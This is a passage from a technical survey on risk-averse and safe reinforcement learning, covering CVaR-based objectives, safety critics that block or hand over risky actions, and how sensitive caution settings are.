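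In their other comparisons, the two approaches also use different underlying algorithms. The whole-return method builds on TD3, a standard actor-critic method, and the stepwise one builds on DSAC, which already learns a distribution. Comparing each with its own risk-neutral version is therefore fairer. The table shows average CVaR scores, with α = 0.1 for HIV treatment and 0.2 for the robots.

| Task | TD3, risk-neutral | TD3, whole return | DSAC, risk-neutral | DSAC, stepwise |
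|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 44.6 | 53.8 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.4 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Hopper | 95.3 | 99.1 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Walker2D | 67.0 | 93.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

In the HIV task, the learner chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. The robot tasks randomly penalise running too fast or leaning too far. HalfCheetah, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. All the risk-sensitive learners maximised a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR.

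The whole-return version improved the tail on all four tasks, while the stepwise version made it worse on two. Moghimi and Ku suspect that stepwise caution becomes excessive in long tasks. But risk aversion can't be the only reason for the improvement. On the HIV task, the whole-return version also raised the mean score from 71.7 to 100.3, although plain TD3 is already trained to maximise the mean. Some of the gain may come from learning a distribution, which plain TD3 does not do. On Hopper, a simpler actor-critic learner with no risk aversion had the best tail score of any method, 104.6.

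The results were more mixed when the learners trained only on recorded data. On Walker2D, the whole-return objective raised the CVaR score from 69.8 to 81.9. On Hopper, it lowered the CVaR score from 56.6 to 43.4 and the mean from 68.3 to 54.2. Moghimi and Ku attribute such drops to the low quantiles, which the learner has to estimate from few samples even though a risk-averse learner gives them the most weight.

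They also trained investment policies on records from a return-maximising trader, using a stock fund, a gold fund and cash. The records covered the first 80% of 2005 to 2024, and the policies were tested on the rest. With 20% of the weight on the mean and 80% on CVaR, the CVaR score in the test period rose from 0.8 to 30.7, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value shrank from 24.3% to 15.3%. The mean score fell from 100.0 to 84.5.

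Splitting the money equally between the three assets beat this cautious policy on all these measures, with a CVaR score of 40.8, a mean score of 89.0 and a largest fall of 3.6%. Moghimi and Ku explain that the recorded trader was aggressive and never held such a diversified portfolio, so a learner restricted to the records could not find it. A designer who wants cautious behaviour from recorded data should first check that the records contain some, and compare the result with a simple cautious rule.

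### Applying the measure to a separate cost

CVaR of the return does not reflect damage that leaves the return unchanged, as in the earlier feed tank example. Several methods from 2025 define a separate cost signal for damage and apply the risk measure to that signal.

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. Hitting an obstacle or entering a restricted area produced a violation cost. A quantile learner with 32 quantiles handled the task, and its training loss included a penalty if the CVaR of the violation costs exceeded a limit.

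Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 448 goals with the CVaR penalty, 329 with a penalty on the average violation cost, and 239 with the plain quantile learner. The average violation cost hardly differed, at 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. In these tests, the CVaR penalty made the robot better at reaching goals but left it about as safe as before, although Enwerem and colleagues describe the outcome as safer.

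The formula for the penalty may explain why. As printed, it uses violation costs that the learner has already stored, which do not depend on the network's parameters. The penalty therefore adds to the loss without affecting how the learner adjusts its values. The two risk levels tested, the worst 10% and the worst 5% of costs, also gave identical results. The increase in goals remains unexplained. Anyone who uses the method should check that the penalty in the code depends on the actions the network prefers.

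Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR and related measures to the rewards of individual steps. The designer can use a measure in the objective, in the constraints or in both. For a threshold b, the learner replaces each reward r with

b − (1/α) max(b − r, 0)

With α = 0.1 and b = 10, a good trip on the short route counts as 10 and a damaging one as −590. The average is −20, which is the route's CVaR. When the thresholds are fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with altered rewards, so a designer can use an existing learning algorithm and adjust the thresholds and constraint weights in an outer loop.

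Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, turning the constraints into weighted penalties in this way does not change the solution. They find no comparable result for earlier methods with CVaR constraints on the whole return. They also report fewer violations of the risk constraints on standard benchmarks.

Their criterion differs from the CVaR of the total. Two short-route trips at α = 0.05 score −100 again, because the worst 5% of steps are all damaging and a good trip cannot make up for a bad one. The criterion therefore suits harm that matters at each moment, such as excessive force on a patient, better than costs that count toward a cumulative budget.

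### Blindness to success

An agent that learns only from its worst episodes can miss a good strategy it has already tried. The problem first became clear in methods that adjust the policy directly. These methods collect a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and discard the rest. They then make the actions in each remaining episode less likely, in proportion to how far its return is below the α-quantile. If the remaining returns are all equal, none is below the quantile, so the policy doesn't change.

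Suppose the robot uses such a method with α = 0.01 and batches of 400 trips, and takes each route half the time. About ten trips per batch end in damage, so the four worst returns are all −50 and the robot learns nothing, even though the long route returned 6 on about 200 trips. The CVaR stays at −50 until the robot takes the short route on fewer than one trip in five. A quantile learner avoids this problem because it scores each route separately, the short one at −50 and the long one at 6.

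Greenberg, Chow and colleagues named the problem blindness to success in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and demonstrated it in a task called the Guarded Maze. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short path passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes, and an agent that meets the guard loses a random number of points, 32 on average. The short path has the best average return, but a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

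The standard CVaR method took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and all returned −32, so the method had nothing to learn from them.

Larger batches make this worse. Let f be the fraction of episodes that share the lowest return, N the batch size and n the number of training steps. If f is greater than α, the probability that the learner ever gets past the problem is at most

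n × exp(−2N(f − α)²)

With f = 0.25, α = 0.05, N = 400 and a million training steps, this is less than one in ten million. Starting from a policy trained for the average return doesn't help either, because that policy already tends to take the short path.

The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training with α = 1, so the learner uses every episode, and lowers α gradually to its final value over the first 80% of training. The second makes harsh conditions more common during training, here by changing how often the guard appears and how much it takes, and reweights the episodes to correct for this.

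In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with both the gradual change in α and the harsher conditions. With only the gradual change, it learned from successful episodes but settled on the short path because it was not cautious enough early on. With only the harsher conditions, it still did not learn from successful episodes.

CeSoR also helped in a driving game, where a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without a collision. At α = 0.01, it reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse than a risk-neutral learner even on CVaR, the measure it optimizes. In a third task, renting servers for an online service, the standard method kept eight running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose.

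CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible outside one, for instance by choosing the hours when a car collects data. CeSoR also works only with methods that adjust the policy directly, although Greenberg and colleagues found similar limitations in distributional learners.

### Optimistic exploration

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in WCSAC, a quantile learner that maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. In a modified Guarded Maze, WCSAC sometimes took neither path and never reached the goal. They think it overestimated the cost of the long path and then avoided the experience that would have corrected the estimate.

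ORAC keeps the cautious policy but explores with a more optimistic one. It trains several networks from different starting points on the same experience. Where their estimates differ, the learner probably lacks data. For exploration, ORAC adds a multiple of this difference to the estimated reward and subtracts a multiple of it from each estimated quantile of the cost. It then shifts the policy's usual action towards a higher optimistic reward and a lower optimistic cost, giving the cost less weight when its optimistic estimate is below the limit and more when it is above. The maximum size of this shift decreases to zero during training.

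The optimism applies only to uncertainty that comes from limited experience. If the networks agree that an action has a 5% chance of a large cost, its CVaR stays high. An unfamiliar action can look acceptable until the learner has tried it often enough for the networks to agree.

In the modified maze, the short path costs 20 if the guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long path always costs 4. The limit is 5 and α is 0.05. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the average cost of the short path is 4.7, so a learner that limits only the average can take it, but its CVaR is 20. McCarthy and colleagues trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps and counted how many runs learned the long path:

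| Chance of a guard | Limit on the average cost | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

ORAC also needed fewer steps. With the more frequent guard, it averaged 230,000, compared with 308,000 for WCSAC, counting a failed run as 500,000. But optimism alone was not enough, because agents in early experiments got stuck without exploring the long path properly. McCarthy and colleagues therefore added a 1-point bonus in one corner to encourage them.

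The improvements were smaller on two standard robot navigation tasks, where the limit was 10. On the easier task, at α = 0.25, ORAC had an average reward of 32.8, compared with 32.1 for WCSAC, and a CVaR of the cost of 10.0, compared with 10.6, though both differences are well within the variation between runs. On the harder task, at the same α, ORAC had the higher reward, 11.2 compared with 10.1, but both methods exceeded the limit, ORAC with a CVaR of 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4.

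A building simulation tested ORAC and WCSAC on random power cuts, which are rare events that the agent could prepare for but not prevent. The agent had to keep rooms at a comfortable temperature, draw little electricity from the grid and store enough energy for the power cuts. With a cost limit of 720, the CVaR was 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC, and the average reward was −1,299 for ORAC and −1,418 for WCSAC. A learner that limited only the average cost had a higher average reward, −606, but its CVaR was 861. During power cuts, rooms were outside the comfortable range 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

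These tests suggest that optimism helps most when caution keeps the learner away from the only acceptable strategy, and makes less difference when the cautious learner already performs reasonably well. ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, as McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge. It deliberately tries actions whose cost is uncertain, and some of them will turn out to be damaging.

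## Limiting exploration by a risk measure

McCarthy and colleagues made a cautious learner explore more boldly, but most methods that apply a risk measure to exploration keep the learner away from actions that look dangerous, without changing the action values. Some add a score that makes those actions less attractive, and others block any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

### Steering towards predictable actions

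Gehring and Precup steer exploration with a score called controllability, which is high when the effects of an action are easy to predict. It is minus the mean absolute temporal-difference error, and the learner updates it after every step:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − η′(|δ| + C(s, a))

The step size η′ is smaller than the η used for action values, so that the values settle first and the errors become less noisy. The learner then takes the action with the highest

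Q(s, a) + wC(s, a)

where the designer chooses the weight w.

For the robot choosing between two routes, controllability settles at −5.7 on the short route and 0 on the long one. The short route scores 7 − 5.7w, so the robot switches to the long route at w = 0.175. The learned value of the short route is still 7, so a designer who later sets w to 0 restores the risk-neutral choice without retraining. Gehring and Precup see this as an advantage over methods that optimise the mean and variance together. In longer tasks, though, w also affects the learned values. Gehring and Precup trained with Sarsa, whose values depend on the actions the learner takes next, and w influences those actions.

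Controllability has the same weaknesses as the error it measures. At w = 0.2, the robot avoids the lucky route as well as the short one, because both have a mean absolute error of 5.7. It does not avoid the rare-disaster route until w reaches about 1.2. Like a fixed penalty, steering does not cap damage. If the short route's ordinary reward rose from 10 to 12, the switching point would rise to about w = 0.49, and a robot with w = 0.2 would go back to the short route.

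The learner also has to learn that the short route is unpredictable. Suppose the value has already settled at 7, controllability starts at 0, and η′ is 0.01. At w = 0.2, the robot needs about 210 trips on the short route before the score changes which route it chooses, and about ten of those trips damage the robot.

### Experiments with controllability

Gehring and Precup first tested the controllability score on an 18 × 18 grid with slippery patches. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, running into the border gives −10, and leaving a slippery cell gives a random reward between −12 and 10. Over 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each, the learner that used the score learned faster than plain Sarsa, and its returns varied less. Intermediate weights gave the most stable values at every step size. However, the random reward averages −1, the same as an ordinary step, so the experiment doesn't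 show whether the score helps the learner avoid harm as well as noise.

In the second test, the learner could not observe the full state, and several states looked the same. Two paths led to a goal, identical except that one contained a state with a unique appearance. The learner with controllability settled on that path sooner. A weight of 0.5 on controllability helped, but a very large weight slowed learning because the learner explored too little.

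The third test was helicopter hovering with random wind. Each of the four controls had four settings, which gave 256 possible actions. Gehring and Precup ran each version 50 times. They tuned the learning rate for plain Sarsa (w = 0) and kept it for the other weights. This favoured plain Sarsa, but both versions with controllability still flew for significantly longer. At w = 50, flight times improved sharply early in training, but the learner then explored too little and its final policy was suboptimal. Gehring and Precup suggest reducing w gradually.

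They explain that a helicopter needs many good actions to keep flying but can crash after one bad one. It can usually return to the same situation later, so it loses little by postponing an unfamiliar action. Surviving longer also gives the learner more experience. These conditions do not hold in every task, so the result may not carry over to tasks where an opportunity comes only once.

García and Fernández's survey describes an older score, proposed by Law in 2005, which combines the entropy of an action's outcomes with its expected return. Entropy measures how hard the outcome is to guess:

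H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. The entropy is 0.29 bits for the short route, 0.01 for the rare-disaster route and 0 for the long route. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so losing 50 points and losing 5,000 count the same. A route that damaged the robot on every trip would also have an entropy of 0, so the score needs the expected return as well. To calculate the entropy, the learner has to record how often each outcome follows each action, and this record is already a simple model of the environment.

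### Blocking actions above a limit

A blocking rule checks each action before the learner takes it. With a risk critic ρ(s, a) and a limit d, one step of training works like this:

1. The task policy, which is trained for reward, proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the probability that the action will lead to an error state.
3. If the estimate is at most d, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it draws another one or hands control to a fallback policy.
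4. The learner updates the critic and the policies with the result.

Suppose the robot uses d = 0.02, and its critic starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. The robot takes the short route until a trip ends in damage, which happens on the twentieth trip on average. That trip raises the estimate to 0.1, and the rule blocks the route from then on. The block also applies to random picks, so the robot suffers no further damage. A steered robot that still makes random picks on 10% of trips would damage itself an average of 2.5 times per thousand trips.

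Blocking can also make an overestimate of risk permanent. With d = 0.08, the short route's true risk of 0.05 is acceptable, but the same accident raises the estimate to 0.1. The robot never takes the route again, so it never makes the safe trips that would lower the estimate. A neural network might revise the estimate by generalising from other states, though not necessarily in the right direction.

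### Redrawing the action

*Learning to be Safe* presents SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning). The learner first practises and trains its critic where failures are tolerable, for instance in a simulator, then moves to a harder task. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the limit, and chooses among the rest. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

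Early in practice the policy is nearly random, so reckless actions often follow careful ones and make them look dangerous in the critic's training data. The researchers therefore trained the critic on recent episodes in which it was already blocking actions. During practice they also favoured actions just below the limit, to teach the critic where the boundary lies.

SQRL was tested in three simulations. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a standard learner fell about three times as often. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell 1% of the time. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any competing method, but the standard learner rotated it better. These rates exclude failures during practice.

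SQRL is guaranteed to keep every policy it tries on the new task within the limit if four assumptions hold, but the experiments did not enforce them. The critic must be exact, the practice data must cover every state and action in the new task, and every safe state must offer a safe action. Any action that can lead directly to failure must also do so with a probability above the limit. With d = 0.02, the rare-disaster route violates the last assumption because its risk is only 0.001.

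### Handing over to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* trains a task policy only to maximise reward and a separate recovery policy to minimise estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. Like the critic, the recovery policy is first trained on recorded violations, such as a robot driving into the nearest obstacle.

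Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward and the recovery policy overrides it by reversing. If the learner records reversing as the action, the task policy gets no training data on what follows when it proposes driving forward, and it may keep proposing it. The researchers therefore recorded the proposed action with the observed result, as if the override were part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

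They compared the method with five other safe-learning methods in six simulated tasks, using ten runs each, and tuned every method for the ratio

(successes + 1)/(violations + 1)

Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was three times as high over three runs. SQRL and the other methods that used a critic started from the same pre-trained one, so the difference comes mainly from how each method used it. But the ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. A method with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 9.2, and one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9.

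The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, on a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others. Removing the recorded violations hurt performance badly, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after pre-training hurt much less. They normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

On the block-pulling tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than a model-free one. The researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. The researchers suggest using the critic to request human help in such cases.

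### Overestimating the risk

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. An extra term in the training objective raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. This increases the estimated risk of actions that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried.

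Before each step, the learner samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold depends on recent failures:

(1 − γ)(d − average failures per episode in the last round)

With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the failure rate rises above d, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can be that low, so the learner always chooses the least risky action it has sampled.

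Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after every policy update. The bound starts from d, and one of the terms added to it is

√(2m) γA/(1 − γ)²

Here m limits how much the policy can change in one update, and A is the largest average change in risk at any state from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times A. If A is only 0.001, the term is 1.4. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative unless the critic's overestimation, which the bound subtracts, is large enough to bring it below 1.

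In tests on five simulated tasks, including walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. But with the limit set to 0, the learner still failed quite often early in training because the critic was inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

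*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares both kinds of critic with the true safe states of a simple moving system. SQRL's training rule identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the chosen threshold. The conservative rule guarantees overestimation only on average, so the critic can still underestimate the risk of a particular action. A learner that searches through many actions for one that passes may find one whose risk the critic underestimates.

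### Judging an action by the backup policy

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the combined policy, which mixes task and recovery actions. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that this can block actions that would be safe if the backup policy took over straight afterwards, because the estimate includes the risk of later task actions. Their critic instead estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and following the backup policy from then on. As the backup policy improves, the rule allows more actions.

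On its own, this test allows small risks to add up. Suppose each of a corridor's ten steps carries a 1% risk of damage, and the backup policy can leave the corridor safely at any point. Each step is within a 2% limit, but a robot that takes all ten has a 9.6% risk of damage. RECREG therefore spreads the limit over the episode. An equal split allows 0.2% per step, which blocks every step in the corridor. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal splits too conservative and prefer a running budget, where the learner subtracts each step's immediate risk from what remains. In the corridor, this allows two steps before the backup policy takes over.

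How soon the guarantee applies depends on what the learner knows. If the designer supplies the exact transition probabilities, the overall limit holds from the first step of training. If the learner estimates them, the limit holds with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the required number of tries is

(horizon/permitted error)² × number of states

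With 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an error of 0.01, this comes to 100 million tries of each action in each state, including the dangerous ones. The model-free version relies on the critic's estimates converging, so it gives little protection at the start.

RECREG also differs from Recovery RL by giving blocked actions a value of 0 in the task policy's own table, so that the task policy stops proposing them. It therefore changes some action values as well as restricting exploration. The convergence proof requires non-negative rewards, since otherwise a blocked action's value of 0 could be higher than the value of every allowed action.

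In tabular tests, RECREG reached the desired level of safety in almost every task, with some shortfalls in the larger ones. Competing methods, including Recovery RL, were less consistent. These results cover only the last 100 training episodes of each run, so they do not show how much damage the learners caused earlier. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version with a learned model on the submarine game Seaquest, where one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the competing methods and rarely broke the rule.

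### When to hand back control

A fallback policy also needs a rule for when to stop. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses two risk thresholds. A safety policy, trained beforehand in simulation, takes over when the estimated risk rises above the upper threshold, and the exploring policy gets control back when the risk falls below the lower one. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching between the two policies.

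Their measure of risk is the number of steps the safety policy would need to reach a safe region, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. If the system gets too close to its physical limits, they set the risk to the maximum.

The tests used a pole-balancing cart that had to reach different positions and a simulated drone. On the cart, setting both thresholds to 30 steps prevented mistakes in every run, but the cart reached few of its goals. Setting both to 70 let it reach more goals but caused many mistakes. The best compromise was an upper threshold of 70 and a lower one of 30. On the drone, however, equal thresholds were safer than a pair with a gap, so a designer can't assume that a gap improves safety.

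The quality of the safety policy also made a large difference. On the cart, with thresholds of 70 and 30, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies and used each in three exploration runs. One allowed no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. All the mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, which suggests the safety policy had little training in those situations. The protected cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unprotected learner, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track.

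### How starting beliefs affect a risk limit

A critic that produces a single number does not show how much evidence supports that number. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) have the learner keep a range of beliefs about where each action leads. The learner starts with a prior, its belief before any experience, and updates it after every step. The method is not model-free, but it shows how much the starting belief affects a blocking rule.

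For each action, the learner estimates the average risk over the next few steps and the variance V of its belief about that risk. It allows the action if

average risk + √(VK/(1 − K)) ≤ d

The required confidence K starts high and falls as the learner revisits a state. The margin is three standard deviations at K = 0.9 and shrinks to zero as K falls to zero. If no action meets the requirement, the learner takes the one with the lowest average risk.

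Mitta and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge. A move goes in the intended direction 96% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The learner can see which cells within two steps are unsafe, but it has to learn how its moves work. They compared three priors: one with no information, a weak belief that moves usually work, and one that matched the true probabilities. The table shows averages over ten learners, each with five possible actions. Episodes not counted in the table ran out of time.

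| Prior | Limit d | Episodes | Crossed the bridge | Entered an unsafe cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 81% | 11% |
| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 34% | 28% |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 85% | 6% |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 77% | 0.1% |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 81% | 3% |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 84% | 0.2% |
| Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 28% | 66% |

Without prior information, the stricter limit made the learner less safe. The first time it came near an unsafe cell, it estimated that every action had a risk above 1%, so it picked one at random. If it stayed in place and nothing happened, staying became the action with the lowest estimated risk. The learner then chose to stay on every visit until it slipped into the unsafe cell.

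The accurate prior was also less safe than the weak one at the same limit. A learner with the accurate prior correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping in a particular direction, so it would walk right beside the unsafe cells. With the weak prior, the learner estimated this chance at 6.25%, so it stayed one cell further away. This error happened to provide a safety margin. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the learner with the weak prior and a limit of 0.01 crossed the bridge in only 4% of episodes and entered unsafe cells in 3%.

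### Starting from a safe policy

Steering and blocking help little until the learner knows what is dangerous. A controllability score or estimated risk of 0 can mean either that an action is safe or that it is untried. The learner can learn what is dangerous from recorded violations, practice in a simulator, a good prior or an initial policy that already works safely.

García and Fernández take this approach in PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), which adds noise to a safe controller. The learner first stores example states with the controller's actions in them, then keeps any noisy variations that improve the reward. Before each action, the learner measures the distance from its current state to the nearest stored one. If the distance is above a threshold, the state counts as unknown and the safe controller takes over.

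This rule measures risk by unfamiliarity, so it can be used before any crash has occurred. It helps explain why their helicopter never crashed at the medium noise level. But the learner can only try small variations on what the controller already does. Mitta and colleagues object that the rule assumes nearby states are about equally safe. In the cliff exercise, the last cell on the path is one step from the drop.

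### Why complete exploration leads to disaster

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores thoroughly enough cannot avoid some damage. The proof concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is modest, because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no available action would do better.

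The argument starts with an agent that stops trying some course of action after a certain number of tries. Its experience fits the true environment and fits equally well a second environment in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would not be optimal in the second environment, because it never makes that try. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it has to keep trying every course of action whenever the same kind of situation keeps recurring.

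Suppose one of these courses of action leads to disaster with probability at least p. The chance of avoiding disaster after n separate tries is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With the short route's 5% risk, it is about 0.6% after 100 tries. In the long run, the agent therefore either meets the disaster or loses the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because this would mean a great loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world.

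The proof assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It also doesn't establish how soon the disaster comes. The tries can become increasingly rare, so an agent could run safely for longer than anyone needs it to. The result therefore counts more against promises of eventual optimality than against exploration over a limited period.

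A learner can avoid the conclusion by giving up that promise. A blocking rule does this by leaving some actions untried, even if one of them would have been the best. An agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring against the expected loss may also stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the second action gives 0 at step 100, trying it again lowers the expected score to at most 0.46, so the agent does better by staying with the familiar action.

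Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information the agent expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. They prove that, if the agent's planning horizon stays bounded, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert at earning reward, but the designer has to trust it to avoid disaster. For a flying task, Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot as the mentor.

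## Setting the risk hyperparameters and testing how sensitive the result is

A designer without a trusted mentor has to set the learner's caution with a number, such as a weight on variance or a limit on the probability of damage. In the two-route example, the short route gives a reward of 10 on 95% of trips and −50 on the rest, and the long route always gives 6. Most of these caution settings have a switching point, where the robot changes from the short route to the long one.

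### Switching points

A switching point occurs where the adjusted value of the short route equals 6. With a weight k on variance, this gives 7 − 171k = 6, so k = 1/171, or about 0.0058.

For CVaR, suppose α is above 0.05. The worst fraction α of trips then contains all the damaging ones, and ordinary trips make up the rest:

CVaR_α = [0.05 × (−50) + (α − 0.05) × 10]/α = 10 − 3/α

This equals 6 at α = 0.75, and the robot takes the long route at any smaller α. The same approach works for the other settings, although θ requires a numerical search. The table also gives the switching points for rewards ten times as large, and for damage on 2% of trips instead of 5%.

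| Setting | Robot takes the long route if | Rewards × 10 | Damage on 2% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| k, weight on variance | k > 0.0058 | 0.00058 | 0.040 |
| θ, exponential aversion | θ > 0.0098 | 0.00098 | 0.036 |
| κ, weight on bad surprises | κ > 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.556 |
| α, fraction of worst outcomes | α < 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| w, weight on controllability | w > 0.175 | 0.175 | 1.19 |
| p, penalty (damage left out of the reward) | p > 70 | 700 | 190 |
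| d, limit on the probability of damage | d < 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Gaskett's β is missing because it has no effect when an episode contains only one choice.

The damage rate changes abruptly at a switching point. At κ = 0.15, the final policy damages the robot on 50 of every 1,000 trips, and at κ = 0.16 it never does. In a task with many states, the states switch at different settings, so the overall damage rate usually changes more gradually.

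### Reward scale

Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the gap between the two means by 10 and the variance by 100, so k has to shrink by a factor of 10. So does θ, because exponential utility depends on the product θR. The penalty p is an amount of reward, so it has to grow by the same factor. The other four don't change, because α and d are fractions of trips, κ sets the relative weight of good and bad surprises, and w multiplies an error that has the same units as the action values.

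Granados and Pacheco used very different values of θ across the tasks in their experiments. They used θ = 1 in the pendulum task, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1. In the three harder robot tasks, where the noise had a standard deviation of 7 or 10, they chose θ from 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05. For normally distributed noise with variance σ², exponential utility subtracts θσ²/2 from the value of a single noisy step. This penalty is 0.5 for the pendulum and also 0.5 for noise of standard deviation 10 at θ = 0.01, even though the two values of θ differ by a factor of 100.

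Copying a setting from a paper is also risky because the same symbol can mean different things. Moghimi and Ku list several ways of weighting the quantiles and call the parameter α in all of them. A smaller α makes CVaR more cautious but the exponential weighting less cautious. McCarthy and colleagues use two formulas, one that defines α as the fraction of worst outcomes to average and another that defines it as the fraction to leave out. With α = 0.05, the short route has a value of −50 under the first definition and 6.8 under the second, which is high enough for the robot to take it.

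### Settings do not carry over between environments

Suppose a designer trains the robot in a simulator with a 5% accident rate, chooses κ = 0.3 and sees no damage from the final policy. The designer then trains it with the same setting in a warehouse where the rate is 2%. The lower rate raises the value of the short route to about 7.8, so the robot takes it and has 20 accidents per thousand trips, compared with none in the simulator.

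Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The short route now has a mean return of 8.8, so avoiding it gives up an average of 2.8 points per trip instead of 1. A designer who wanted fewer than 10 accidents per thousand trips should have set d = 0.01, which keeps the robot on the long route in both places.

Each of the other settings also implies a maximum acceptable accident rate, but that maximum depends on the payoffs. In this example, a robot that maximises CVaR takes the short route if the accident rate is below α/15, which is 0.67% at α = 0.1. If the long route paid 8 instead of 6, the threshold would halve to α/30. With the original payoffs, the threshold is 2.3% at κ = 0.5 and 0.12% at θ = 0.1.

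Under a per-step limit on the probability of damage, the total risk grows with the length of the episode. *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Sauer, 2025) converts between per-step and per-episode limits. A 0.05% chance of a crash at each step becomes a 39.4% chance over an episode of 1,000 steps. It would be 4.9% over 100 steps and 92% over 5,000. A per-step limit chosen for a short task can therefore be far too loose for a long one.

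For tasks without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest splitting the overall limit by giving step t, counted from 0, a share of 6/(π²(t + 1)²). With an overall limit of 5%, the first step's limit is about 3% and the tenth's is about 0.03%. A designer can instead tune the per-step limit freely, but then the safety guarantee no longer holds.

### Interactions with other settings

The switching points in the table assume accurate values, which a learner with a fixed step size never has. If the robot keeps taking the same route, the variance of its estimate is about η/(2 − η) times the variance of the return. For the short route with ordinary updates, this gives a standard deviation of 3.0 at η = 0.1, 0.9 at η = 0.01 and 0.3 at η = 0.001, compared with a gap of only 1 point between the two routes.

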